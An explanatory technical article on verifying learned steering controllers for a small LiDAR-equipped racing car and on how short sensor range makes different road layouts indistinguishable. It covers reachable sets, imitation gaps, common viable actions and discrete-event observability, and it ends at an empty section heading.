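# Safety assurance for learned driving controllers when limited sensor range makes different roads look the same

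## What the controller senses and what a safety guarantee claims

Safety assurance for automated driving means producing evidence, before a vehicle drives on its own, that its control software will not cause a crash. This is harder when the software is a learned controller, a neural network trained to turn sensor readings into steering, throttle or braking without rules written by an engineer, and harder still when the sensor has a short range. For example, a one-tenth-scale racing car drives down a hallway at 2.4 metres per second towards a sharp right turn, and its only sensor reaches 5 metres. While the whole corner is beyond that range, the sensor gives the same readings as it would in a straight hallway, and the network has to steer on those readings alone. Whether anyone can still prove that the car will stay off the walls depends on what the sensor measures and what "prove" means.

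### How LiDAR measures distance

The car's sensor is a LiDAR (short for light detection and ranging). It fires a laser pulse, times the echo and converts the time into a distance:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}c\tau$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light, $\tau$ is the round-trip time, and the half is there because the light travels out and back. An echo from a wall 5 m away arrives after about 33 billionths of a second. The sensor sweeps the laser around and measures one distance in each of many directions, called rays.

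A LiDAR's maximum range depends on sunlight, the target's reflectivity and the weather. The timing circuit registers an echo only when the signal crosses a threshold, which has to sit well above the noise that sunlight produces in the detector. Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, sets the threshold at five times the standard deviation of the noise and defines the maximum range as the distance at which the echo just reaches it. Echoes weaken with distance and are fainter from dark surfaces, so the same sensor can detect a white wall from farther away than a black one. Hokuyo's *UST-10LX Specification* (2014), for a small scanning LiDAR that fits on a robot, gives a range of 10 m on white paper and 4 m on a surface that reflects a tenth of the light. Road vehicles carry much stronger units. Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin (2026), in *A Sensor-Centric Survey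 of Autonomous Driving*, cite one with a reported range of 250 m on poorly reflecting targets, but note that in heavy rain or dense fog the chance of detecting a distant object falls well below one half.

When no echo comes back, sensors commonly output their maximum range. The racing car's sensor model does this, returning 5 m for a ray that meets nothing within 5 m. Open Robotics' *Informational Distance Measurements*, a convention for robot software, points out that such a value could equally be a real surface at exactly the limit, and recommends a special "infinity" value instead. This removes that ambiguity but doesn't show why the echo is missing. On the Hokuyo sensor, a single error code covers both the case where there is no object and the case where an object reflects too little light. A missing echo is therefore only weak evidence that the space within range is empty, and it gives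 no evidence about what lies beyond the range.

### The racing car

The car belongs to a research and competition platform called F1/10 or F1Tenth, now called RoboRacer (*AROLA*, 2026). A group at the University of Pennsylvania made it a test case for proofs about neural networks. In *Case Study* (2019), Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues put it in a hallway with right-angle turns. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021), by Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, extended the problem to tracks with several kinds of corners.

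Both works describe the car's motion with a bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one steered wheel and the two rear wheels into one fixed wheel. Four numbers capture the car at any moment: its position $(x, y)$, its heading $\theta$ and its speed $v$. They change according to

$$\dot x = v\cos\theta,\qquad \dot y = v\sin\theta,\qquad \dot\theta = \frac{v}{\ell}\tan\phi,\qquad \dot v = -c_a v + c_a c_m(a - c_h)$$

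where $\phi$ is the steering angle, $a$ the throttle and $\ell = 0.45$ m the car's length. The researchers measured the remaining constants on the real car ($c_a = 1.633$, $c_m = 0.2$, $c_h = 4$) and held the throttle at 16. The speed then settles where $\dot v = 0$, which is at $0.2 \times (16 - 4) = 2.4$ m/s. The controller never brakes or accelerates. It only chooses a steering angle, ten times a second, so the car covers 24 cm between one decision and the next, and the 5 m its sensor can reach amounts to about two seconds of driving.

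The full LiDAR scan has 1,081 rays spread over 270 degrees. In the 2021 study the controller receives 21 of them, spaced 11.5 degrees apart, from 115 degrees on one side of the heading to 115 degrees on the other. The rest are discarded because each ray that might strike either of two walls splits the analysis into separate cases, so the effort of a proof grows exponentially with the number of rays. In a footnote to the 2019 study, Ivanov and colleagues explain the 5 m limit by saying that they found their own LiDAR's measurements unreliable beyond that distance, although typical LiDARs reach farther.

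The controller is small, with two layers of 64 artificial neurons in the 2021 version. It learned by reinforcement learning, using trial and error in simulation to improve a score. In the 2019 study, each time step without a crash earned ten points, hard steering outside the turns brought a small penalty, and a crash brought a penalty of a hundred points. This training does not guarantee sensible behaviour in situations it missed, and neural networks sometimes react sharply to tiny changes in their inputs, so a good score in simulation does not show that the controller is safe.

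### State, reading and action

The state, written $z$, is the true situation: the car's position, heading and speed, together with the layout of the road around it (and, on a public road, the traffic). The controller never receives the state. It receives a reading $o$, and an observation function $h$ links the two:

$$o = h(z), \qquad u = \pi(o) = \pi(h(z))$$

The controller is the function $\pi$ and its output $u$ is the action, here a steering angle.

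For the racing car, $h$ follows from trigonometry. When the car is in the middle of a straight hallway 1.5 m wide, facing along it, the walls are 0.75 m to either side, so a ray at angle $\psi$ from the heading hits a wall at a distance of $0.75/\sin\psi$. The rays 11.5 degrees off centre read 3.76 m, the next pair read 1.92 m, and the readings keep getting shorter toward the sides. Only the ray pointing straight ahead detects no wall, and it reads 5 m.

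If the car moves half a metre down the hallway, all 21 numbers stay the same. They also stay the same if the car goes faster, because a single scan contains no information about speed. This is called partial observability, meaning that the readings do not determine the state. Most of this ambiguity is harmless, since a car in the middle of a long straight hallway should steer the same way wherever it is along the hallway. It becomes a problem when two states produce the same reading but require different actions, as when one hallway continues straight and another bends just out of range. If $h(z_1) = h(z_2)$, then $\pi(h(z_1)) = \pi(h(z_2))$, and training cannot change that. A controller with memory can also use earlier readings, but those help only if they differed between the two roads.

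### Reachable sets and closed-loop verification

A proof has to cover infinitely many starting states, whereas a simulation follows the car from only one. The usual tool for such a proof is the reachable set, which contains every state the system can get into from a given set of starting states. If no reachable set contains a crash, no run from those starting states can end in one. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) distinguishes this forward computation from a backward one, which begins with a target set and finds the states that lead into it. The forward computation suits the question here, which is whether a given controller is safe from a given start.

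A toy version fits on a few lines. Suppose only the car's sideways offset $e$ from the centre line matters. In the 2021 model the car's centre must stay at least 15 cm from a wall, so in a 1.5 m hallway the offset must stay below 60 cm. The sensor measures the offset with an error $n$ of at most 2 cm, and at each step the controller removes half of the offset it measures:

$$e_{\text{next}} = e - \tfrac{1}{2}(e + n) = \tfrac{1}{2}e - \tfrac{1}{2}n$$

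If the car starts anywhere within 10 cm of the centre, its offset is at most $5 + 1 = 6$ cm after one step and at most 4 cm after two. Each set of possible offsets lies inside the one before, which proves that the car stays safe for any number of steps, from any of these starting points and with any pattern of sensor error within the bound.

The same sum fails if a program treats the offset and the correction as unrelated. It might first work out the range of the correction $\tfrac{1}{2}(e+n)$, which is plus or minus 6 cm, and then subtract that from an offset of plus or minus 10 cm, getting plus or minus 16 cm. This leaves out the fact that a car too far left always gets a correction to the right.

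| Step | Largest offset, exact (cm) | Largest offset, careless (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 | 38.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 58.8 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 89.1 |

By step 5 the careless sets extend through the wall, although the car never comes near it. The true offset never exceeds the bounds in either column, but only the exact bounds are tight enough to prove that the car avoids the wall. Tools cannot compute exact reachable sets for a neural network coupled to a car, so they compute sets that are certain to contain the exact ones and try to keep the excess small. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite et al., 2025) uses Taylor models, which represent each quantity as a polynomial plus an interval of leftover error. The polynomial preserves the kind of dependence that the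 careless calculation ignored. Cutting the starting set into thin slices and treating each one separately also helps, but it takes more computing.

Closed-loop verification applies this procedure to the controller, vehicle and sensor model together. The sensor model $h$ maps a set of states to a set of readings, the network maps the readings to a set of steering angles, the bicycle model turns those into a new set of states, and the cycle repeats. Checking the network alone can show, for instance, that similar readings produce similar steering, but showing that the steering keeps the car off the wall requires analyzing the whole loop. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that the method requires every component in the loop to be open to analysis. This is a heavy demand for the sensor, because somebody has to write down $h$.

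### What a guarantee depends on

Ivanov and colleagues define a controller as safe if every trajectory that begins in a stated set of initial states always remains in the safe region. A specific guarantee must also state what the safe region is and how long the car drives. In the 2019 study, the car starts anywhere in a 20 cm-wide strip in the middle of the hallway and drives for seven seconds, long enough to round one corner and get about halfway down the next hallway. During that time it must never come within 30 cm of a wall.

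The claim therefore includes the starting states, the time horizon, and the vehicle and sensor models. The vehicle model ignores sideways slip, which Ivanov and colleagues justify by the car's low speed. Driving the car near its top speed of 40 miles an hour would require a different model and a new proof. The sensor model assumes that each ray returns the exact distance to the first wall within range. On the real car, a shiny surface can deflect a ray so that a wall appears as open space, and the proof does not cover such runs.

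The set of roads is the condition that matters most for a short-range sensor. Every corner in the 2019 hallway is a 90-degree right turn of known dimensions, so a long reading ahead can only mean that the turn is not yet in range, and ambiguity between different roads does not arise. It does arise in the 2021 version, where the road may be any sequence of straight segments, 90-degree turns and 120-degree turns in either direction. That version also drops the seven-second limit by requiring the car to leave each segment in a state from which it can safely enter any other. One drawback is the narrow range of starting states. The researchers' algorithm computed an entry region 8 cm wide and 24 cm long, in which the heading may vary by about a third of a degree in total and the speed must be exactly 2.4 m/s.

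### Proof, probabilistic bound and test result

People use "safe" for claims of quite different strength. A proof by reachable sets covers every run that satisfies its assumptions, including runs too unlikely to appear in any test. It does not estimate how likely the assumptions are to hold in a real hallway. A failed proof attempt does not show that the controller is dangerous, because the computed sets may have been too large, as in the careless column above.

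A probabilistic bound holds with a chosen probability rather than for every run. Geng and colleagues use one when no trustworthy worst-case limit on sensor error is available. They record many runs, derive an error limit that will hold for a new run with the chosen probability, and use that limit in the reachability computation. The resulting sets contain the car throughout a run with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, up to one run in twenty may leave the computed sets, though leaving them need not mean crashing. The probability applies to new runs that arise in the same way as the recorded ones. If sharp turns were rare in the recordings, a controller could fail on most sharp turns and the overall probability bound would still hold.

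A test result describes particular runs. In the 2019 study, the researchers built twelve controllers with 21 rays each and drove each one ten times in a real hallway whose reflective surfaces they had mostly covered. Four of the twelve finished all ten runs without hitting a wall. If the runs are independent, a controller that crashes in 26% of runs has a one in twenty chance of ten clean runs. Ruling out a crash rate above one in a thousand with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 runs without a crash. With the surfaces uncovered, the same four controllers each crashed once or twice in ten runs.

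Testing has an advantage when a system is too complex for a proof, because it can treat the controller and its environment as a black box. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues) describes simulation methods that deliberately search for disturbances that make a system fail, or for the most likely way it could fail. Finding a crash proves that the simulated system can crash, but a search that finds none may have missed one.

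## How short range makes different roads look the same

The racing car's 21 readings do not change as it drives down a straight hallway. This simplifies a proof, because an argument about one point in the hallway holds at every other point. Ivanov and colleagues built the same property into a comparison version of the controller, which received exact distances to the corners instead of LiDAR readings. They cut those distances off at 5 m so that a corner farther away had no effect.

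The drawback is that a turn at the end of the hallway also has no effect on the controller until at least one ray returns a distance that a straight hallway would not produce.

### When the corner first changes a reading

Ivanov and colleagues note that a turn may be out of range when the car enters a segment, but they do not calculate how long it stays hidden. The figures below, which are not in their study, follow by trigonometry from the dimensions it gives. The hallway is 1.5 m wide. For a 90-degree right turn, the position of the exit region implies that the inner corner is 5 m beyond the entry and the facing wall is 6.5 m beyond it. The calculation assumes the car enters in the middle of the hallway, pointing straight ahead.

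Two kinds of change can reveal the turn. A ray aimed at the right-hand wall may pass the inner corner and meet open space, or the ray pointing straight ahead may come within 5 m of the facing wall. The ray nearest the heading on the right is 11.5 degrees off it, and it meets the wall at a point

$$\frac{0.75}{\tan 11.5^\circ} \approx 3.69 \text{ m}$$

ahead of the car. It passes the corner once the car is $5 - 3.69 = 1.31$ m into the segment. The front ray changes slightly later, at $6.5 - 5 = 1.5$ m. All the other rays on the right meet the wall closer to the car, so they pass the corner later still.

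For the first 1.31 m, then, the 21 readings are exactly those of a long straight hallway. At 2.4 m/s this stretch takes 0.55 seconds, during which the controller makes five or six decisions from these readings, depending on where in the 24 cm entry region it makes the first. A stretch like this, where the sensor cannot tell one road layout from another, is called an ambiguous region.

When the side ray passes the corner, its reading jumps from 3.76 m to the sensor's 5 m limit, because the facing wall is 5.29 m away along that ray. The jump shows that the hallway isn't straight, but not which turn is coming. If the 120-degree right turn also has its inner corner 5 m from the entry, the side ray jumps to 5 m there too. The front ray distinguishes the two turns because its reading starts to shorten after 1.5 m in the 90-degree turn, but only after about 2.2 m in the sharper one, where the outer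 wall is farther ahead.

The car's sideways position also affects how soon a turn shows up. In the entry region, the car can be up to 8 cm right of centre. From there the side ray would not pass the corner of a right turn until 1.71 m, so the front ray changes first, at 1.5 m. A left turn of the same dimensions shows up after 0.92 m, because the car is farther from the wall that ends.

In this hallway the ambiguity ends early. The first changed reading arrives about 3.5 m before the inner corner, so the controller has roughly fifteen decisions left before it gets there.

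### Range and ray spacing

A long sensor range is of little use if no ray points in the right direction. If a wall is at sideways distance $w$, a ray at angle $\alpha$ from the heading meets it $w/\tan\alpha$ ahead, so narrower rays reach farther down the hallway. But the distance along the ray is $w/\sin\alpha$, and if that exceeds the sensor's range $R$, the ray reads $R$ whether the wall is there or not. The most useful ray is therefore the narrowest one that still reaches the wall within range. For a centred car and a 5 m range, that ray is about 8.6 degrees off the heading, but the 21-ray controller has no rays between 0 and 11.5 degrees.

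The full scan has a ray every quarter of a degree. Its ray at 8.75 degrees hits the wall 4.87 m ahead, so an opening could in principle change a reading after the car has gone 13 cm. The table repeats the calculation for other sensors in the same hallway, with the car centred.

| Range | Angle between rays | Distance driven before any reading changes | Decisions on the straight-hallway reading |
|---|---|---|---|
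| 3 m | 11.5° | 3.23 m | 13–14 |
| 3 m | 0.25° | 2.10 m | 8–9 |
| 5 m | 11.5° | 1.31 m | 5–6 |
| 5 m | 0.25° | 0.13 m | 0–1 |
| 10 m | either | 0 m | 0 |

The figures for the full scan are optimistic. At 8.75 degrees the reading goes from 4.93 m to 5.00 m when the wall ends, and a sensor error of a few centimetres could hide that change. Turning the car a quarter of a degree to the left would lengthen the ray by the same amount, though it would also shorten the matching ray on the left, so a controller that compared the two rays could distinguish a turn from the end of the wall. Ivanov and colleagues (2019) mention a related difficulty for proofs, which is that when a ray runs almost parallel to a wall, a small uncertainty in heading becomes a large uncertainty in distance. A controller that waited for a jump of at least half a metre would have to rely on the ray at 9.75 degrees, which passes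 the corner after 0.64 m, still about half the distance the 21-ray controller needs.

The last row is close to the listed specification of the car's usual sensor. *Optimizing Real-Time Performances for Timed-Loop Racing under F1TENTH* (2022) lists the platform's LiDAR with a range of 10 m and 40 scans a second. If its readings were reliable out to 10 m, the front ray would detect the facing wall 3.5 m before the car entered the segment. Small racing cars don't have to use a 5 m limit or 21 rays, but any finite range leaves some corner too far away to detect.

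Sparse readings are also common in controllers that nobody intends to verify. *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025) describes a learned controller for the same type of car that averages the scan down to ten values and adds the current speed and steering angle. If the ten values divide the scan evenly, each one combines about a hundred rays, so a distant opening that affects three or four of them barely moves the average. The value then changes gradually instead of jumping when the opening appears. The speed input removes one ambiguity, since the controller can respond differently to the same scan at different speeds.

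### Perceptual aliasing beyond the hallway

Roboticists use the term perceptual aliasing when different places give the same or nearly the same sensor reading. *Degeneracy-Orthogonal Geometric Constraints for LiDAR SLAM* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes it in tunnels and underground pipes, where the cross-section repeats over long distances. Software that recognises places by their shape computes nearly identical descriptions for different points along the tunnel, so it can wrongly match a new place to one the robot has already visited.

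Camera images of different places can also look alike. *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* (2026) examines a recording made in the same surroundings as its map, but with the window blinds in different positions. For one stretch of the recording, none of the nine best-matching map images came from the right place, although the map contained an image taken nearby. The researchers searched for such a stretch, so this example shows that aliasing happens but not how often.

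*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict their surroundings, defines state aliasing as the case in which a system's internal state fails to separate different physical situations. The sensor reading may be insufficient, or the software may have discarded details that mattered or made poor use of past readings. The racing car has both a sensor problem and a software problem. In the first 13 cm of the segment, even the full scan contains no trace of the turn. From there to 1.31 m, the sensor measures the opening, though faintly at first, but the software discards the rays that carry it. Extra training cannot help a 21-input network in either stretch, though extra rays can help in the second.

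### What memory adds

A controller with memory can act on everything it has received and done so far:

$$h_t = (o_0, u_0, o_1, u_1, \ldots, o_t)$$

A network can use memory to tell two situations apart only if their histories differ. Suppose the car enters either a straight hallway or a turn, from the same position and with the same past. The first reading is the same on both roads, so a deterministic controller picks the same steering angle. The car then moves the same way and gets the same second reading, and this repeats until some ray passes the corner. The network will steer identically on both roads for the first 1.31 m, however much memory it has.

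Memory can help when the roads differ further back. If one road has a doorway 3 m before the turn and the other has none, a controller that retains the earlier scan can tell them apart. On a track whose hallways are all the same length, a controller might also use the time since the last corner to predict when the next one is due. In the 2021 version of the racing problem, however, straight segments may have any length above a minimum and any segment may follow any other, so the road behind the car contains no information about the road ahead.

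Real readings contain noise, and two noisy situations are indistinguishable when they produce the same distribution of readings. If the distributions differ even slightly, averaging many readings will eventually separate them, provided the errors are independent, which they often aren't. In *Memory Is Not Ground Truth*, Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues (2026) had a four-legged robot with four cameras return to places where it had earlier found an object, and recorded whether an image-recognition model found the object again. In some matched trials, the record of failures was identical whether the object was still there or the researchers had removed it. Returning to nearly the same spot often reproduced the same failure, so ten misses could be little more evidence than one. The researchers therefore count repeated misses from almost the same viewpoint (within 15 cm and 7.5 degrees) only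 once. A new miss counts separately if the robot has moved at least half a metre or turned at least 20 degrees. Searching for objects indoors is very different from steering, but the same problem arises when a car scans the same misleading wall ten times.

Memory can also introduce errors. Wang and colleagues note that a remembered obstacle or map entry becomes stale when the world changes and no new observation corrects it. If a hallway has been blocked since the previous lap, a controller that remembers it as clear may have worse information than one with no memory.

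### Maps and odometry

The obvious remedy is to give the car a map and locate the car on it, as teams in the racing competition do. *ForzaETH Race Stack* (2024) describes a car of the same scale that estimates its motion from the motor and the steering command (a form of odometry) and combines this with data from an inertial sensor. It then matches its LiDAR scans to a map of the track made beforehand. Once the car's position is established, the map shows a corner 20 m away that the sensor can't detect.

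A particle filter is a common way to do the matching, and *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* (2024) describes the method step by step. The program keeps a large set of guesses, called particles, about the car's position and heading. At each step it moves every particle according to the last control command, weights each one by how probable the latest scan would be from there, and takes the weighted average as its estimate.

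In a long straight hallway, particles at different distances along it predict the same scan, so the weighting step gives them the same weight. The scan still corrects errors in sideways position and heading, but the estimate of distance travelled depends on the motion step alone, and its error grows until a corner comes into range. If slipping wheels make the car overestimate its travel by 5%, the estimate is off by 1 m after 20 m of hallway, a distance the car covers in about four decisions at 2.4 m/s. Adding a map therefore replaces uncertainty about which road the car is on with a usually much smaller uncertainty about how far along that road it is.

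Wheel slip is a problem at racing speeds. *Robustness Evaluation of Localization Techniques for Autonomous Racing* (2024) compares two localization programs on a one-tenth-scale car at up to 7.6 m/s. Cartographer, which builds a map and aligns scans with it, performed best under normal conditions but poorly when the wheels slipped. SynPF, a particle filter, performed better than Cartographer when odometry was poor.

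LiDAR can also supply the odometry itself, by lining up each scan with the one before, but this fails in the same places where the map alone is not enough. Two scans of a uniform hallway line up equally well at many displacements along it, and Kim and colleagues show that the resulting drift can badly compress a map of a pipe. Their software corrects the drift by detecting joints and rings in the tunnel wall, recording the fine surface shape around each, and recognising them when the robot drives back. This works only on the return trip, and only if the wall has such features. *SUPER ODOMETRY 2.0* (2026) instead uses a camera as a second sensor. In a long corridor of an abandoned hospital, the system gave more weight to the camera's motion estimate in the middle section, where LiDAR could not measure progress along the corridor, and returned to LiDAR near the end.

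All of these remedies add information that the 21 readings lack, but they also add assumptions to any safety claim. A proof for a car with a map holds only if the map is right and the position error stays within some limit, and it covers only the mapped track. Ivanov and colleagues wanted a proof for any sequence of their five segment types, including sequences that nobody has mapped.

### What training does with an ambiguous reading

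Without extra information, a deterministic network gives one response to each reading, and training decides which. In reinforcement learning, the method behind the racing controllers, training favours the response with the best average score, so the result depends on how often each road occurred. Suppose an ambiguous reading allows two responses. A bold one scores 10 points on a straight road and loses 100 in a crash if a turn follows, while a cautious one scores 8 on either road. If a share $p$ of the training examples were straight roads, the bold response has the better average when

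$$10p - 100(1-p) > 8, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.982$$

With these invented numbers, a controller that crashes at every turn scores best on the training objective once turns make up less than about one in 55 examples. The effect is general, and a larger crash penalty lowers the threshold without removing it. Such a controller cannot be proven safe, even if its average score is good.

Short sensor range also causes a problem for imitation learning, in which a network copies an expert's recorded actions. The expert is often a program inside a simulator with access to the true state, so it can respond to a corner beyond the range of the learner's sensor. For example, an expert might steer 2 degrees left to prepare for a right turn, 2 degrees right to prepare for a left turn, and straight ahead otherwise. At the hallway entrance, the learner gets the same reading in all three cases. If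 training minimises the squared error, the learner's best output is the average of the expert's actions, weighted by how often each road occurred. With half the examples straight, 40% right turns and 10% left turns, the learner steers $0.4 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.6$ degrees to the left in all three cases. The expert never steers at that angle, and before a left turn it steers in the opposite direction.

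Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove a general version for learners that output a probability for each action:

$$\pi_{\text{learner}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{expert}}(S) \,\big|\, f(S) = o\big]$$

Here $S$ is the true state, $f(S)$ is the part of it that the learner receives, and the average is over the states in the training data. They call the resulting difference between expert and learner the imitation gap. The result assumes that the network can represent any response and that training finds the optimum, so weak training does not cause the gap.

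Their "lighthouse" example shows how bad the averaged behaviour can be. An agent starts in the middle of a row of squares, with a goal at one end or the other, and can detect only nearby squares. The expert knows which end has the goal and walks straight there. The learner gets the same sensor reading in both cases, so it steps left or right with equal probability until an end comes into range. If it has to get 18 squares from the middle to detect an end, this takes 324 moves on average, whereas choosing either direction and sticking to it takes 18. The expert never demonstrates this search because it already knows where the goal is. By the same logic, a driving expert that has access to the road around the corner has no reason to demonstrate slowing down as a precaution.

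Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, measured the effect in a small grid world with randomly placed obstacles. The expert received all the squares around the agent and could move in any direction without turning. The learner received only the three squares in front, so it had to turn to check the others. The expert reached the goal every time, but a learner that copied it succeeded in only 12% of runs. Collecting the expert's advice on situations the learner got into raised this only to 15%. A learner trained by reinforcement learning with the same three squares succeeded every time, so the task was possible with limited sensing. When the learner and expert had the same information, the imitation methods matched the expert or came close, which is good evidence that the missing information caused the failure. Their own method, which restricts the expert during its training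 to information that the learner can also recover, reached 100% as well.

A milder version of the problem occurs in driving simulators. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) used CARLA, a widely used simulator of urban traffic, where a rule-based expert with exact knowledge of the scene supplies the training data. They changed the expert to ignore road users and traffic lights outside the learner's camera view. The modified expert also drove more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and kept larger margins when turning across oncoming traffic. They then trained the same network on the same amount of data from the original and modified experts. The driving score, which has a maximum of 100, multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions.

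| | Original expert | Restricted expert |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's score, routes of about 2 km | 22.5 | 34.1 |
| Learner's score, routes of about 150 m | 83.6 | 84.9 |
| Expert's own score, routes of about 2 km | 73 | 73 |
| Expert's own score, routes of about 150 m | 97.0 | 96.8 |

On the long routes, the learner's score rose by half, although the new expert scored no better than the old one and completed less of those routes (93% against 100%). The learner's scores are averages over three trained networks, and this gain is well outside the spread between them. The experiment does not isolate the effect of sensor coverage, because the new expert was also more cautious about things the learner could detect but not measure precisely, and some of the gain may come from that caution.

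The learner also scored far below its expert, 34 against 73. Nguyen and colleagues got better results by changing the network and how it received its route, and by adding sensors. A later version, trained on more data, scored 43 on the long routes with all-round cameras alone and 52 with LiDAR added.

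## When identical readings rule out a guarantee

The ambiguous region at the start of a right turn does not endanger the racing car, because driving down the middle is correct on both roads there. Ivanov and colleagues proved their controller safe on any sequence of the five segment types, even though its mode predictor (the network that identifies the segment type) sometimes made mistakes in simulation when the car was far from a turn.

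Ambiguity alone therefore doesn't make driving unsafe. The harm comes when indistinguishable states have no safe action in common.

### The common viable set

An action is viable in a state if it is safe now and leaves a safe continuation available. Let $V(z)$ be the set of viable actions in state $z$, and let the information set $I$ contain every state that fits everything the car has sensed and done so far. The common viable set is the intersection

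$$V_{\text{common}}(I) = \bigcap_{z \in I} V(z)$$

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) use this intersection in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* to analyse safety gates, components that check a controller's proposed action before the vehicle carries it out. They define a viable action as one that also keeps a prepared fallback available, such as an emergency stop.

If the common viable set contains an action, the car can take that action without knowing which state it is in. If the set is empty, every action is wrong in at least one state the car might be in. A better sensor, a map or a memory helps by removing states from $I$, which can enlarge this set but never shrink it. When the set grows, the controller can use actions it would otherwise have to avoid, although the actions themselves are no safer.

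For example, suppose that the racing car can brake at 4 m/s² as well as steer, and that it can take a sharp turn at up to 3 m/s. Any turn that began less than 3 m ahead would already have changed a reading, so the road may be straight or may turn 3 m ahead. Ten times a second the controller chooses between holding its speed and braking. (The numbers are illustrative, except for the speed of 2.4 m/s.)

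At 2.4 m/s the car is already slow enough for the turn, so both actions are viable on both roads. At 5.5 m/s it needs about 2.7 m to brake to 3 m/s. Holding speed for another tenth of a second would use 0.55 m and leave too little room, so only braking is viable on the turn. Braking is also viable on the straight road, so the controller can brake on either.

If a rival with a map of the track follows close behind, it will brake for a turn but not on a straight road, where it would run into a car that slowed down. The only viable action is then to hold speed on the straight road and to brake on the turn.

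| Situation | Viable on the straight road | Viable on the turn | Viable on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 m/s | hold, brake | hold, brake | hold, brake |
| 5.5 m/s | hold, brake | brake | brake |
| 5.5 m/s, rival close behind | hold | brake | none |
| 7 m/s | hold, brake | none | none |

Even if one action is viable on every road that matches the current readings, there may be no such action later. Suppose the hidden road bends either left or right, and driving straight for one more second is viable in both cases because a driver who knew the direction could still steer in time. If the readings still match after that second, the controller has to steer left on one road and right on the other, but it cannot tell which road it is on. A guarantee for a whole drive therefore needs a safe continuation that the controller can carry out with the information it will have at the time. A fallback that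 works the same way on every road, such as stopping, meets this requirement.

A related difficulty arises in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), which studies filters that block unsafe actions. The study calls a state "stuck" if it is not unsafe but the filter cannot certify any action in it. The filtered controller may do anything in a stuck state, so there is no lower limit on the safety of its next action. There is also no general bound on how often it will enter stuck states. The study's safety proof assumes that the controller cannot reach a stuck state from its starting point.

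### Three kinds of region without a guarantee

In some states a crash is unavoidable even with perfect sensing, because $V(z)$ itself is empty. A car doing 7 m/s needs 5 m to slow down for the turn, so if the turn is 3 m ahead, knowing about it doesn't help. Better brakes would help, and so would a rule that stops the car from reaching that speed there.

Other regions are unsafe for any controller that relies on this sensor. Each state has a viable action, but no action is viable in all of them, as when the rival is close behind. Neither training nor choosing at random can change this. If the controller holds its speed with probability $q$, it crashes with probability $q$ on the turn and $1-q$ on the straight road, so the two crash probabilities always add up to one. The controller needs either more information or a different approach to the ambiguous region, for example at a lower speed.

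In the remaining regions, the guarantee is missing even though a common viable action exists, because this controller doesn't choose that action or the proof method cannot show that it does. Ivanov and colleagues trained single networks, with up to 256 neurons per layer, to drive one whole test track using LiDAR, and none completed a lap safely. Their controller made of several smaller networks did complete it with the same sensor, so the sensor did not cause the single networks' failure.

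They also give an example in which the proof method is at fault. A car 85 cm from the left wall of a straight hallway, pointing about 0.3 degrees to the right, drifts farther right as soon as it moves, and the controller steers it back some steps later. A proof that required the car to stay within 85 cm of the left wall at every step would fail, although the right wall is still some 65 cm away and the car is in no danger. Wan and colleagues likewise note that, under their own definition, an action outside the viable set lacks a certificate of safety but need not lead to a violation.

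A crash or a failed proof for one controller does not show that every controller is unsafe. Showing that requires finding states with identical histories and no viable action in common. Checking the states in pairs may not be enough, because any two of three roads can share a viable action even when no action is viable on all three. Proving a single controller safe from a given region, with the given sensor, is enough to show that safe driving there is possible.

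### An older condition on events that look alike

Engineers who designed control logic for factories and guided vehicles solved a version of this problem in the 1980s. They described a system as a sequence of separate events, such as a vehicle entering a section of track. A supervisor can forbid some events but detects only some of them. Two sequences look alike to the supervisor if it detects the same events in both.

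The condition for a supervisor to exist comes from *On observability of discrete-event systems* (Lin and Wonham, 1988). *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) explains it using a set $K$ of permitted event sequences. $K$ is observable if, whenever two permitted sequences look the same to the supervisor, every event that could follow both is either permitted after both or forbidden after both. A supervisor can enforce exactly $K$ if and only if $K$ is observable and controllable. Controllable means that the supervisor never has to forbid an event it cannot prevent.

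In Ramadge and Wonham's example, two vehicles use a one-way track with four sections between two stations, and they must never be in the same section. There is a stoplight but no detector between the first and second sections, so once the leading vehicle has entered the first section, the supervisor cannot tell whether it is still there or has moved on to the second. Letting the other vehicle start would cause a collision if the leading vehicle is still in the first section, but would be safe if it has moved on. The set of all collision-free sequences is therefore not observable, and the supervisor has to give some of them up by holding the second vehicle at the station, which is the common viable action here.

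Deciding how much to give up is harder. A single most permissive supervisor always exists under full observation, but may not exist when some events go undetected, because two sets of behaviour can each be enforceable while their union is not. Ramadge and Wonham avoid this problem with a stricter condition called normality. It always has a largest solution, but the supervisor never forbids an event that it cannot detect. In the track example, the supervisor leaves the stoplight after the first section unused, and the second vehicle waits at the station until the leading one has reached the fourth section. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, found a condition of intermediate strictness. It also has a largest solution, but it allows the supervisor to use such a stoplight and so generally permits more behaviour.

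Under this condition, two event sequences either look alike or don't. A driving controller needs a probabilistic version, because readings from a noisy sensor can be partly distinguishable and a designer may be willing to accept a small risk.

### A limit on any safety gate

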